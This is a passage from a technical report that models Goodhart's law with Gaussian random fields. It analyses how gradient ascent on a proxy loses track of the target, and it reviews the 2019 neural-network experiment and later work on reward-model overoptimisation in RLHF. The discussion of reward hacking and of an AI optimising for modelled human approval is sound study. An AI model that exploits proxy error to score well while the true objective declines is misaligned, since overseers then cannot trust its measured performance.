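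In high dimension the second term is no longer small. A cube of side ℓ has a diagonal of ℓ√d, so in 85 dimensions its opposite corners are more than nine correlation lengths apart, and one value cannot represent the whole cube. Cells about ℓ across have sides of roughly ℓ/√d, so L becomes L√d in the formulas. For L = 10, ℓ_V = 1, ℓ_W = 0.1 and d = 85, this lowers the factor √(b/a) from 1.41 to about 1.23, and the high-dimensional form of the Euler characteristic gives nearly the same number. The value retained at ρ² = 0.3 is then 0.67 instead of 0.77, and the cap applies only above ρ² = 0.66. A proxy with ρ = 0.89 is still above this threshold, since ρ² ≈ 0.79. If d keeps growing while the lengths stay fixed, the factor tends to 1 and the value retained tends to ρ. The leading-order claim that the fraction does not depend on dimension is therefore reliable only while √d is small compared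 with L/ℓ_V, or if the correlation lengths grow as √d.

### Why the proxy itself is harder

The Euler characteristic describes the maximum of one field at a time. The proxy is a single smooth field, so the theorem covers it, but the approximation may become accurate only at very high levels. *Limit theorems for excursion sets of stationary random fields* (2013) gives the approximation error as a constant times exp(−u²(1 + α)/2), for some positive α. Two points much closer together than ℓ_V, but much further apart than ℓ_W, have nearly the same target value and independent errors. Their proxy scores have correlation ρ², and both exceed u standard deviations with probability of about exp(−u²/(1 + ρ²)). The Euler characteristic can count two such peaks separately, although there is only one maximum. So α can be at most (1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²), which is 0.11 for ρ² = 0.8. At u = 5, the factor exp(−αu²/2)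 is therefore at least about 0.25, so the approximation is unreliable for the proxy in the example. The two-level model accounts for this clustering of high peaks in good regions.

The cells also introduce inaccuracy by making the target flat within a region. A smooth target slopes away from its peak, so maximizing the proxy sacrifices some target value for a larger error nearby. In the example with ρ² = 0.8, a rough estimate of this loss is 5 to 10 per cent of the target's maximum. The proxy's best point is therefore only near-best for the target, although the formula gives 1. The formula for a slow error has a similar weakness when the target is a very small part of the proxy. Even a gentle slope in the error then outweighs the target and keeps the proxy's best point close to the error's peak. The floor √(1 − b/a) therefore fails once ρ is around (ℓ_V/ℓ_W)² or smaller, which is 0.01 when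 the error's correlation length is ten times the target's.

In *Statistical mechanics of a single particle in a multiscale random potential*, Fyodorov and Bouchaud (2007) derive the hierarchy directly from random fields in space. They add several independent Gaussian fields, each with its own small-scale cutoff, and let the cutoffs grow as different powers of the system's size. In the limit of a large system, they recover Derrida's model with one level for each cutoff. The cutoffs must grow as different powers because lengths that differ only by a fixed factor eventually behave like a single length, as the figures for growing boxes showed. They also let the region's radius grow as √d and make the covariance depend on squared distance divided by d. This avoids the problem with the diagonal and keeps the number of effectively independent sites at about R^d, where R is the rescaled radius.

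As the temperature falls, their particle settles first into a few large areas and then into smaller areas within them, which corresponds to the two freezings of the blade search. However, the correlations in their fields decline with the logarithm of distance and do not vanish beyond a single length. Their calculation takes the limit of infinite dimension and uses the replica trick, a non-rigorous method from physics. *On an explicit construction of Parisi landscapes in finite dimensional Euclidean spaces* (Fyodorov and Bouchaud, 2007) presents the result for finite dimensions as a conjecture. The result supports using a two-level model for well-separated lengths, but it does not prove the formula for the value retained.

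## Slopes and curvature when the error varies over short distances

With 85 numbers to choose, the engineer cannot search the whole box. A more realistic method is to start from some shape and keep changing it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. The result depends on how well the slopes of the proxy and target agree, and the slopes can agree far less than the values do.

As in the previous section, U = V + W, with V and W independent and isotropic. To avoid extra factors of 2, the covariance of each field at distance r is now written as σ² exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)). Both ℓ_V and ℓ_W are therefore smaller than in the first section by a factor of √2, and their ratio is unchanged. Derivations and figures without a named source are original to this report.

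### Slopes and second derivatives

Take one field f along one coordinate, and write k(h) for the covariance at distance h. The slope is the limit of (f(x + h) − f(x))/h, whose variance is 2(k(0) − k(h))/h². For small h,

k(h) ≈ σ² (1 − h²/(2ℓ²) + h⁴/(8ℓ⁴)),

so the variance of the slope is σ²/ℓ². The second derivative is the limit of (f(x + h) − 2f(x) + f(x − h))/h², whose variance is (6k(0) − 8k(h) + 2k(2h))/h⁴. The terms in h² cancel, which leaves 3σ²/ℓ⁴. Making ℓ ten times shorter therefore makes typical slopes ten times steeper and typical second derivatives a hundred times larger.

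*Expected number density of critical points of smooth Gaussian random fields* (Kuriki, Matsubara and Iso, 2026) lists the corresponding covariances for any smooth isotropic field. At a given point, the slope is independent of the value and the second derivatives. The value and the second derivative along any coordinate have covariance −σ²/ℓ², which is negative because the field tends to curve downwards where it is high.

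Since V and W are independent, the covariance of a slope of U with the same slope of V is just the variance of V's slope. The correlations of U with V are therefore

- 1/√(1 + (σ_W/σ_V)²) for values,
- 1/√(1 + (σ_W/σ_V)² (ℓ_V/ℓ_W)²) for slopes,
- 1/√(1 + (σ_W/σ_V)² (ℓ_V/ℓ_W)⁴) for second derivatives.

With σ_V = 1, σ_W = 0.5, ℓ_V = 1 and ℓ_W = 0.1, they are:

| | Variance due to target | Variance due to error | Correlation of proxy and target |
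|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Slope | 1 | 25 | 0.20 |
| Second derivative | 3 | 7,500 | 0.02 |

An error that varies slowly has the opposite effect. With ℓ_W = 10, the slopes of the proxy and the target have correlation 0.999, and following the proxy's slope is almost as good as following the target's.

### The first steps of an ascent

At a random starting point in d dimensions, the proxy's steepest slope is about √(26d), or 47 for the blade. Moving in that direction raises the target by about d/√(26d) = √(d/26) per unit of distance, or 1.8 for the blade. Moving in the target's own steepest direction would raise it by √85, or 9.2. So following the proxy raises the target about a fifth as fast as possible, as the slope correlation implies.

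The target's gain is even smaller relative to the proxy's, at only 1/26, or about 4 per cent. An engineer who instead chose among random shapes by score would gain 0.8 units of target per unit of proxy. The target falls from the first step in about 3 per cent of cases in 85 dimensions and in 38 per cent in three dimensions.

The ascent also ends quickly. *Expected Number and Height Distribution of Critical Points* (Cheng and Schwartzman, 2015) gives a formula for the density of local peaks in the plane. In a square of side 10, the formula gives about 9 peaks for the target and 884 for the proxy. Every starting point leads to some peak, so the ascents that end at an average proxy peak start within an area of only 0.11, about a third of a unit across. The target hardly changes over that distance.

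Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, calculate how the number of peaks grows with dimension, to leading exponential order. In 85 dimensions and a box of side 10, their formula gives roughly 10⁷⁸ peaks for the target and 10¹⁶² for the proxy. In a box of side 1, the target most likely has no interior peak, while the proxy has about 10⁷⁷. Azaïs and Delmas (2025), in *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, prove that if the region's volume grows slowly enough with dimension, the expected number of critical points shrinks exponentially.

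### Target values at the proxy's local peaks

How good is the target where an ascent stops? The average over all local peaks of the proxy has a simple exact answer.

Let T(x) = −ΔU(x)/d, where ΔU, the Laplacian, is the sum of the second derivatives along the d coordinates. T is the average downward curvature, or sharpness, of the proxy at x. V(x) is uncorrelated with the proxy's slopes at x, and by symmetry it depends on the proxy's second derivatives only through T. Given that x is a peak of U with sharpness T, the expected target value is therefore

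T · Cov(V, T) / Var(T), with Cov(V, T) = σ_V²/ℓ_V².

To find the average T at a peak, one can use a lemma of Cheng and Schwartzman, by which the matrix of second derivatives has the same distribution for every smooth isotropic field, apart from a scale factor. The average sharpness at a peak is thus the same multiple of that factor for U as for V. Working out the expected target at the peaks of each and dividing gives

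average target at the proxy's peaks / average target at the target's own peaks = correlation of second derivatives.

This holds in every dimension if each peak counts equally. When the two correlation lengths are equal, the ratio is ρ, which agrees with the first section. Here the ratio is 0.02.

Bray and Dean show that in high dimension, a typical peak of a squared-exponential field is about 2√d standard deviations high. For the blade, this puts the target's peaks at about 18.4, whereas the target's value at a typical proxy peak is about 0.37. The proxy score there is 9.6, of which 9.2 is error. Applying the shrinkage factor of 0.8 to that score would predict a target value of 7.7. An ascent is more likely to end at peaks that attract it from a wide area, so the average target value it reaches may differ somewhat from 0.37.

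Exhaustive search over the same fields does much better than an ascent. In the three-number example of the previous section, the target's value at the proxy's global maximum was about 90 to 95 per cent of the target's own maximum, or more than 3 standard deviations. The average target value at the proxy's local peaks in that example is below 0.05. An ascent does worse because it compares points only within a small part of one region. With two or three numbers to choose, the engineer can approximate exhaustive search by restarting the ascent many times and keeping the highest peak, but with 85 numbers the restarts would reach a negligible share of the peaks.

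### Why the shrinkage rule fails

For a fixed point x, the best estimate of V(x) from U(x) alone is still sU(x), with s = 0.8 here. In the first section this estimate was also right for points that a search had chosen, because the remainder V(x) − sU(x) was independent of the whole proxy field. With different correlation lengths, the covariance of the remainder with U at distance r is

sσ_W² (exp(−r²/(2ℓ_V²)) − exp(−r²/(2ℓ_W²))).

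This is 0 at r = 0 and 0.19 at r = 0.3. A high proxy score at distance 0.3 from x is therefore evidence that the target at x is higher than sU(x). The scores around the top of a narrow spike are low, so the shrinkage rule overestimates the target there.

The best estimate has to use the whole proxy field, and it is easiest to write in terms of waves. A stationary Gaussian field is a sum of waves whose random amplitudes are independent for different frequencies. Let S_V(ω) and S_W(ω) be the variances per unit of frequency, or spectral densities, of target and error. At each frequency, the problem is the familiar one of estimating a normal variable from itself plus independent noise, so the estimate multiplies the proxy's wave by

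S_V(ω) / (S_V(ω) + S_W(ω)).

Engineers call this the Wiener filter. *Field-level inference in cosmology* (Leclercq, 2025) derives the same estimate for fields on a grid, using covariance matrices instead of spectral densities, and gives the variance that remains. Astronomers use the filter to remove noise from maps of galaxies. *Wiener Reconstruction of The Large Scale Structure* describes how it suppresses noise by roughly the ratio of the prior variance to the sum of the prior and noise variances. The weights in Gaussian process regression have the same form (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*).

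If target and error share one covariance shape, the ratio of their spectral densities is constant and the filter equals s at every frequency, which brings back the shrinkage rule. For two squared exponentials, the filter is

1 / (1 + (σ_W²/σ_V²)(ℓ_W/ℓ_V)^d exp((ℓ_V² − ℓ_W²)|ω|²/2)).

In three dimensions with the lengths above, the filter keeps at least 99 per cent of each wave longer than 2.3 and removes at least 99 per cent of each wave shorter than 1.2. Filtering raises the correlation between the proxy and the target from 0.89 to 0.998, and the correlation between their slopes from 0.20 to 0.99.

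Let m(x) be the filtered proxy. The difference V − m is independent of the whole field U, so the first section's argument applies with m in place of ρU. If a search uses only the proxy and returns a point z, then E[V(z)] = E[m(z)]. The engineer should therefore maximise m rather than U. Doing this exactly requires the covariances of the target and the error, and proxy scores over a wide area around each point.

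### Smoothing before climbing

Gaussian smoothing is a simpler method. It replaces the proxy at x with its average over random points around x, where each coordinate is shifted by a normal amount with standard deviation h. This multiplies a wave of frequency ω by exp(−h²|ω|²/2), so like the Wiener filter it removes short waves and keeps long ones. Smoothing changes a field's variance from σ² to σ²(1 + 2h²/ℓ²)^(−d/2) and its correlation length from ℓ to √(ℓ² + 2h²). The error loses variance much faster than the target because its correlation length is shorter.

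For the three-number example, smoothing has these effects:

| Smoothing radius h | Slope correlation with target | Average target at the smoothed proxy's peaks, relative to the target's own peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.21 |

A radius of 0.3 almost matches the filter. The last column can exceed 1 because wide smoothing also removes many of the target's own low peaks, leaving mostly peaks in good regions. But with wide smoothing the slope correlation falls again, and the smoothed proxy's best point may move away from the target's. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) also warns that smoothing removes poor local optima but may move the global one. A search can start with a wide radius to find a good region and then reduce the radius.

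In 85 dimensions, a radius of 0.03 raises the slope correlation to 0.99, because small shifts in every coordinate add up to a distance of about 0.28. But estimating the average accurately takes many points. The errors in the proxy's slope at these points are nearly independent, so if the engineer averages the slope over n of them, the correlation is about 1/√(1 + 25/n), which is 0.71 for 25 points and 0.89 for 100.

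This problem is well known in optimisation. *Convergence analysis for a nonlocal gradient descent method via directional Gaussian smoothing* (2023) considers an objective that can be observed only with a rapidly oscillating error, which creates many local optima that trap ordinary gradient methods. In *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2018) determine the size of error that smoothing can overcome, without assuming that the error is random. The target is a smooth function to be minimised, and the observed function differs from it by at most ν everywhere. Smoothed descent finds an approximate local minimum of the target, to accuracy ε, if ν is at most of order ε^1.5/d. For errors larger by a logarithmic factor, they construct functions on which every method that uses a polynomial number of evaluations fails.

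Exhaustive search tolerates ν of order ε^1.5 with no division by d. The gap between local and exhaustive search therefore also exists for worst-case errors and widens with dimension. The Gaussian error is easier to handle than the worst case because averaging reliably cancels it. Neither result shows that smoothing finds the target's global maximum, since the target may itself have many peaks.

### Sharpness as a sign of error

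In high dimension, the proxy's value and sharpness at a single point are almost enough to tell the target and the error apart. Taking the Laplacian multiplies a wave of frequency ω by −|ω|². In a squared-exponential field, the waves' frequencies have d coordinates that behave like independent normal variables with variance 1/ℓ². Hence |ω|²/d averages 1/ℓ² with a standard deviation of √(2/d)/ℓ², and in high dimension almost all the waves have nearly the same length. It follows that

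−ΔV/d = V/ℓ_V² + a fluctuation of standard deviation √(2/d) σ_V/ℓ_V²,

and likewise for W. The same relation follows from the decomposition by Kuriki and colleagues, in which the matrix of second derivatives is −1/ℓ² times the value on the diagonal plus an independent random matrix.

The engineer then has two equations for two unknowns:

U = V + W and T ≈ V/ℓ_V² + W/ℓ_W².

With ℓ_V = 1 and ℓ_W = 0.1, the solution is

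V ≈ (100U − T)/99 and W ≈ (T − U)/99.

In 85 dimensions, this determines the target to within a standard deviation of about 0.08, whereas the proxy's value alone leaves a standard deviation of 0.45. In three dimensions the fluctuations are much larger, and the best combination of value and sharpness reduces the standard deviation only to 0.30.

Suppose an 85-dimensional search finds two peaks with a proxy score of 15, one with sharpness 930 and the other with sharpness 1,200. The first has a target value of about 5.8 and the second about 3.0. The sharper peak is worse because a target that varies slowly cannot produce so much curvature.

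The engineer can see the difference without computing derivatives, by changing each shape by a distance of 0.3 in many random directions and averaging the scores. On average, such a change reduces the error to about 1 per cent of its value but the target only to 96 per cent. The average score is therefore about 5.6 for the first peak and 3.0 for the second. With a hundred changes per peak, each average has a standard error of about 0.06.

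This near-perfect separation is special to the squared exponential. Bray and Dean identify it as the case in which height and curvature are most tightly linked in high dimension. Other covariances that are valid in every dimension mix squared exponentials of different lengths, so points of the same height can have different curvatures however large d is. At the other extreme, Cheng and Schwartzman describe fields made of waves of a single wavelength, for which the Laplacian determines the value exactly in any dimension. The argument also depends on knowing which function varies faster. If the target had the shorter correlation length, a sharp peak would suggest a high target value.

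Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use sharpness to detect errors in rewards for language models. They assume that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between responses. If the proxy's scores for two responses at distance δ or less differ by more than K, and K exceeds Lδ, then the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them. They prove that the proxy's loss in predicting preferences exceeds the true reward's loss by at least

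2(g(K) − g(Lδ))² · P,

where g is the logistic function and P is the probability that the model produces such a pair. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, for example, the excess loss is at least 0.013.

Ackermann and colleagues then trained language models with a penalty on the steepness of the average proxy reward with respect to the model's parameters. In one run, they trained a small model on school mathematics, using another language model's scores as the proxy reward. The true reward kept improving with the penalty, but without it, the true reward collapsed just as the slope grew sharply. The theory assumes continuous responses, whereas text is discrete, and it links flatness in the parameters to flatness among responses only under further assumptions. As Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge, the result also does not protect against regions where the proxy is flat but wrong. In the Gaussian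 model, a slowly varying error produces such regions because it raises the proxy while adding almost no curvature.

### Errors too rough to have slopes

The slope correlation of 0.20 depends on the error being smooth at very short distances. If its covariance is σ_W² exp(−r/ℓ_W) instead, the variance of (W(x + h) − W(x))/h is about 2σ_W²/(ℓ_W h) for small h. This grows without limit as h shrinks, so the error has no slope. Rasmussen and Williams report that once such a field crosses zero along a line, it almost surely does so infinitely often within any short distance afterwards. The field also has local peaks in every interval, however short, and so does any proxy that contains it.

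A search can still estimate slopes from differences, but the estimates depend on its step size. The table gives the correlation between the changes in the proxy and the target over one step along a coordinate, with the same variances and lengths as before.

| Step | Smooth error | Exponential covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

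When the error is rough, the estimated slope keeps getting less useful as the step shrinks, however small the step gets. An engineer whose coarse mesh adds such an error should compare shapes that differ by much more than ℓ_W, even though textbooks recommend small steps for accurate derivatives.

Smoothing still works here, because the average of a rough function over a Gaussian neighbourhood has slopes even when the function does not. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) shows that a function whose values change by at most L₀ per unit of distance is within 2L₀h of a smooth function whose slope changes at a rate of at most 2L₀/h, where h is the smoothing radius. Reducing h keeps the smooth function closer to the original but allows its slope to change faster. A field with exponential covariance is too rough to have a finite L₀, so the bound does not cover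 it, although the smoothed field is still differentiable.

Roughness alone does not weaken the link between proxy and target. If both have the same exponential covariance shape, neither has a slope at any point, but their changes over a step of any size still have correlation ρ. In standardised units, the target value a search obtains is again ρ times its proxy score. An ascent goes wrong when the error is rougher than the target. Experiments on trained neural networks can test whether this happens in practice (see the next section).

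## Gradient ascent on small neural networks: an experiment of 2019

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, whose taxonomy of Goodhart effects appears in the first section, asked whether local search weakens the link between proxy and target more than random sampling does. He suspected that human approval predicts a plan's value well when people sample plans at random, even in large numbers, but poorly when a local search has optimised them for approval.

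Garrabrant gave the example of an AI system that designs rockets. The system could optimise designs for written specifications, and people could look through them until they approved of one. Alternatively, the system could also optimise for the approval of an accurate model of a person. Garrabrant worried more about the second approach, partly because human approval could then no longer be an independent test of the design.

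### Comparing points with the same proxy score

Garrabrant proposed a test with five steps:

1. Generate a target V, for example by training a neural network on random data.
2. Generate a proxy U, either by adding a random error to V or by training a second network to copy V.
3. Choose a distribution from which to sample points at random.
4. Define a second distribution by drawing a point from the first and then improving its proxy score by local search, for example with k steps of gradient ascent.
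5. From each distribution, keep only the points whose proxy scores fall in the same narrow, high band, and compare their average target values.

The last step is needed because local search usually reaches higher proxy scores than sampling. Without it, a difference in the target could reflect the difference in proxy scores as well as the method used to find the points. Within a band, both groups have nearly the same proxy score and differ only in the method.

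The comparison works only for scores that random sampling can reach. In the 85-dimensional example of the previous section, an ascent typically ends at a proxy score of 9.6. An engineer would need to sample about 2 × 10¹⁷ random shapes to find one that good (own calculation).

### What the Gaussian model predicts

If the target and the error have the same covariance shape, the test should show no difference, because the expected target value is then the shrinkage factor s times the proxy score, no matter which search method found the point.

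With different correlation lengths, the sign of the difference follows from a short argument (own derivation). Suppose a brief ascent raises the proxy score by g, from u − g to u. The expected target at the starting point is s(u − g). During the climb, the target rises on average by s′ per unit of proxy, where

s′ = Var(slope of V) / (Var(slope of V) + Var(slope of W)).

The point therefore ends with an expected target of s(u − g) + s′g. A random point with the same proxy score has an expected target of su, so the difference is

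(s′ − s) g.

The table uses the variances of the previous section, σ_V = 1 and σ_W = 0.5, with ℓ_V = 1.

| Correlation length of the error | Target per unit of proxy, random sampling (s) | Target per unit of proxy, short climb (s′) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | −0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 | +0.14 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.00 | +0.20 |

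At equal proxy scores, local search thus does worse than sampling when the error varies over shorter distances than the target, and better when the error varies over longer ones. The same is true of ascents that continue to a peak. A peak is sharper on average than a random point of the same height, and as explained in the previous section, extra sharpness indicates that more of the height comes from whichever function varies faster.

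### The experiment

Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen ran the test after discussing it with Garrabrant at a workshop. Their target was a neural network with ten inputs between 0 and 1 and three hidden layers of ten tanh units each. They trained it for 5,000 steps on 1,023 random data points, because networks with random untrained weights turned out to be so smooth and similar that a proxy learned them very easily. They then trained a proxy with the same architecture for 1,000 steps on the target's values at 50 random points.

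They then drew a million points uniformly and recorded their proxy and target values. Starting from the same points, they took 50 gradient steps on the proxy with a learning rate of 0.1 and recorded the values again. They sorted both sets by proxy score into buckets of size 0.01 and, in each bucket, subtracted the average target value of the random points from that of the optimised points. They repeated the whole procedure ten times and averaged the results.

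In most buckets the difference was negative, meaning that points found by gradient ascent had lower target values than random points with the same proxy score. In a second version, Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen trained the proxy to match the target's slopes at the sampled points instead of its values, and the difference became positive.

They checked whether grouping points into buckets biased the comparison, which would happen if the optimised points had systematically higher or lower proxy scores than the other points in their buckets. This bias was significant with large buckets, but with the final size it was between 0 and 0.01, which they considered negligible. They also replaced gradient ascent with choosing the best of 100 random points. As they expected, the target values matched those of single random points with the same proxy score. This second check tests the code but not the theory,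 because best-of-n selects only on the proxy score and so must produce this match for any pair of functions.

### Why matching slopes could reverse the sign

The Gaussian model suggests an explanation for the reversal (own argument). If we write the proxy's error as a sum of waves, training on values penalises waves of every length equally, while training on slopes penalises a wave of frequency ω in proportion to |ω|². Slope training therefore removes short waves first, and the remaining error varies slowly. This raises s′ relative to s and can make the difference positive. Slope training also leaves the proxy's overall level undetermined, but adding a constant to every proxy score doesn't affect a comparison between points with equal scores.

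Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen did not report how quickly the errors varied, so this explanation is untested. It would be easy to test by regressing the target's values on the proxy's values at random points, and the target's slopes on the proxy's slopes. The two coefficients estimate s and s′, and their difference predicts the sign for short climbs.

A perfect learner would show no difference in either version, because its proxy would be the target's average value given the training data, as in the model of Aouad and colleagues. The negative result is therefore evidence that the trained network contained features that the 50 values did not support. This is unsurprising because a network of this size has 341 adjustable weights by our count.

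One limit of the design is that slope training used more information, because 50 points supply 50 values but 500 slope components. So the slope-trained proxy may simply have been more accurate. But greater accuracy alone would shrink the difference towards zero, and would not obviously make it positive.

The gradient steps may also have moved points out of the cube on which both networks were trained. In ten dimensions, 89 per cent of random points lie within 0.1 of a face (own calculation), and the published summary includes no rule for points that left the cube. Outside it, no shared training data kept the two networks similar, so part of the negative difference may come from extrapolation rather than from rapidly varying errors inside the cube.

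Finally, Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen used one architecture and one size of training set, and they did not report how much the ten repeats varied. The experiment shows that the sign can be positive or negative, but not which is typical of larger networks.

### Maxwell's argument for maximising the proxy

John Maxwell replied to Garrabrant that the answer depends almost entirely on the shapes of V and W. If the error has many narrow spikes with broad bases, gradient search will climb them, while random sampling will rarely hit them. Gradient search would then do worse than random sampling when the two are compared at equal scores.

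He expected the opposite result from taking the best n points from each group instead of points in the same band. As long as the slopes of V and W are uncorrelated, the proxy's slope still correlates positively with the target's. The best points should be both on a spike of the error and high on the target. More generally, he argued that if a proxy is the target plus unrelated noise of roughly constant magnitude, it is best to maximise the proxy as far as possible, because its highest point will tend to have both high noise and a high target.

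When the covariance shapes are equal, this is the shrinkage rule, and it holds exactly. The rule still describes the global maximum well when the shapes differ, because the value retained there is at least about ρ.

His prediction about the best n points also looks right in the 85-dimensional example, although the average proxy peak has a target value of only 0.37. Each climb adds about 9 units of error, whatever the target value at the start, so ranking the peaks by proxy score still ranks them largely by target value. By this report's rough estimates, the best of a million peaks would have a target value of about 4.7, compared with 4.4 for the best of a million random shapes. However, the million ascents would require far more proxy evaluations.

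The argument fails when we compare individual local peaks. John Wentworth restated it as the claim that the expected target at a point, given the proxy score there, is highest where the proxy is highest. But in the 85-dimensional example, an engineer who can also see the proxy scores around each point should prefer a slightly lower peak if the higher one is much sharper.

Maxwell stressed the condition that the noise be constant. He noted that a machine learning model probably makes larger errors on inputs unlike its training data, so the highest scores may come from those inputs. In a simple example (own calculation), a million independent candidates have target values with standard deviation 1. The errors have standard deviation 0.5 for half of the candidates and 3 for the other half. The candidate with the highest proxy score almost always comes from the second half, and its expected target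 value is 1.5. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate from only the first half would raise the expected target value to 4.2.

The argument also holds only if the errors don't have heavy tails. Maier and colleagues write that as the error's tail grows heavier than the target's, optimising the proxy becomes useless and then harmful.

### Wentworth's argument for causal graphs

Wentworth accepted Maxwell's conclusion and inferred that random functions are the wrong setting for studying Goodhart's law. He proposed a causal graph instead, a network whose arrows show which quantities influence which. In the story he used as an example, managers judged Soviet nail factories by the number of nails they made, so the factories made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

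In his graph, the economic value of the nails depends on their number, size and strength. The number of machines affects value only through the number of nails, so the number of nails is a safe proxy when choosing how many machines to use. The shape of the mould affects both the number and the size of the nails, so a factory can produce more nails by making them smaller.

A random starting point still would not produce a Goodhart effect. If the mould is as likely to be too large as too small, a change that increases the number of nails is as likely to improve their size as to worsen it. Wentworth argued that most real systems instead start close to a Pareto optimum, because people quickly make any change that improves one quantity without worsening another. At a Pareto optimum no such change remains, so raising the proxy further makes another quantity worse. The target may still rise for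 a while if the factory was making too few nails, but it eventually falls.

The Gaussian model gives the same result for the random start. If value is the number of nails plus other features that vary independently of that number, the error is independent of the proxy, as in the turbine model with its constant of 1. The target then rises, on average, as much as the proxy.

The effect of earlier optimisation, however, does not require a causal graph (own derivation). The ρ identity assumes that the search has no information about R, the part of the target that the proxy does not predict. A starting point x₀ that people have already improved for the target carries such information, because R(x₀) tends to be high there. For a later search that uses only the proxy, the expected target at its result z is

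ρU(z) + √(1 − ρ²) k(x₀, z) R(x₀).

The second term shrinks as the search moves away from x₀. Suppose ρ = 0.9 and the starting blade has a target value of 4.86, about that of the best in a million. Its proxy score is 4.38 on average. A search that ends at an unrelated blade must reach a proxy score of 5.40, about one standard deviation higher, to match the old target value on average. With a smaller gain, the engineer ends up with a worse blade on average. Random functions can therefore produce the kind of loss Wentworth had in mind if the search starts from a good point.

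Wentworth also wrote that optimising a proxy from a Pareto optimum will definitely harm all the other objectives. The definition of a Pareto optimum guarantees only that at least one gets worse, and the gain in the proxy may outweigh the harm. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a formal model of such trade-offs by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020). In the model, a state is a list of features, each with a lowest possible value, and a budget limits which states are feasible. The proxy depends on only some of the features. Raising any feature uses some of the budget, so a process that converges to the proxy's maximum drives every omitted feature to its lowest value, which frees resources for raising the proxy.

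Starting from a Pareto-optimal state is neither necessary nor sufficient for the target to fall when the proxy is maximised. In one of Neth's examples, the target is x + y, the proxy is x, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 with neither feature below zero. The proxy is highest at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, where the target is also about 4.25. The target therefore falls if the starting state is (3, 3), where it is 6, even though that state is not Pareto optimal. It rises if the starting state is (2, 2), where it is 4. In another example, the target is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and the budget is x + y ≤ 5. If both features must again be at least zero, moving from the Pareto-optimal state (2, 3) to the proxy's maximum at (0, 5) raises the target from 8 to 10 (own arithmetic).

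Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave a condition under which the target eventually falls below any chosen level, but only if some omitted feature can go low enough. Neth objects that lower limits on real features may prevent this fall, and that the condition excludes every target that has a lower limit.

David Manheim, Garrabrant's co-author on the later taxonomy, agreed that random functions were a poor starting point. But he had also simulated proxies chosen from random causal graphs and found them no more useful. He argued that people choosing metrics make mistakes about causes or overlook ways someone could manipulate the metric, rather than picking metrics at random for their high correlation with a goal.

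### Later tests with known targets

The 2022 experiments of Gao and colleagues included a comparison similar to Garrabrant's. Best-of-n corresponds to random sampling, as the second check of 2019 showed, and reinforcement learning is a form of local search on a language model's weights. At equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning at first had a lower gold score than best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak. Both signs from 2019 therefore appeared in one experiment. However, the curves compare average scores over all responses, not responses within a narrow band.

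Researchers have since compared training methods for image generators in a similar way. *Explore or Converge? Stage-Guided Per-Step Optimization for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes training with each method until the score on an aesthetic measure approached 6.0, then comparing the images on other measures. The paper's own method ranked first or second on all of them, but its performance deteriorated slightly once the aesthetic score passed about 7. The other measures are also imperfect proxies for image quality, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with a known target. *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) reports that pure gradient search often produces images unlike natural ones and needs additional terms to preserve quality. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tracks the gap between known gold and proxy rewards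 over repeated rounds of training. How quickly the gap closed depended on how the experimenters combined preference data from earlier rounds.

The idea of matching slopes has developed furthest in engineering design. Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching*, consider a proxy learned from a fixed set of past experiments. They compare m steps of gradient ascent on the proxy with m steps on the target from the same start. If the two functions' slopes differ by at most ε anywhere, the resulting target values differ by at most

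mλL(1 + λM)^(m−1) ε,

where λ is the learning rate, L is the target's steepest slope and M limits how fast its slope changes. Each step can add λε to the distance between the two paths, and the existing distance can grow by a factor of 1 + λM.

The bound is useful only for searches that take few or small steps. With the 50 steps and learning rate of 0.1 used in 2019, and with L = M = 1, the bound is about 530ε (own calculation). The target ranged only from 0 to 1, so the bound would guarantee anything only for slope errors below 0.002.

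Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen could calculate the target's exact slopes because their target was a known network. In real design problems the slopes are unknown, so Hoang and colleagues train the proxy to reproduce differences in value between pairs of past designs. On a four-dimensional test function, their method estimated slopes as accurately as ordinary regression for inputs distributed like the training data, and more accurately for inputs from narrower distributions. Inputs from the narrower distributions, which they call out-of-distribution, lie closer to the centre of the training data, so the test does not show how the method performs beyond that data.

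The advantage of slope matching can disappear when there is little data. In *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave ten methods only the worst 1 per cent of the known designs in six problems. On two robot-design problems, slope matching beat ordinary regression followed by gradient ascent, but it lost on the four problems with DNA or RNA sequences. On those four, its scores hardly varied between runs and equalled those of a variant trained differently, so the search may have returned its starting designs almost unchanged.

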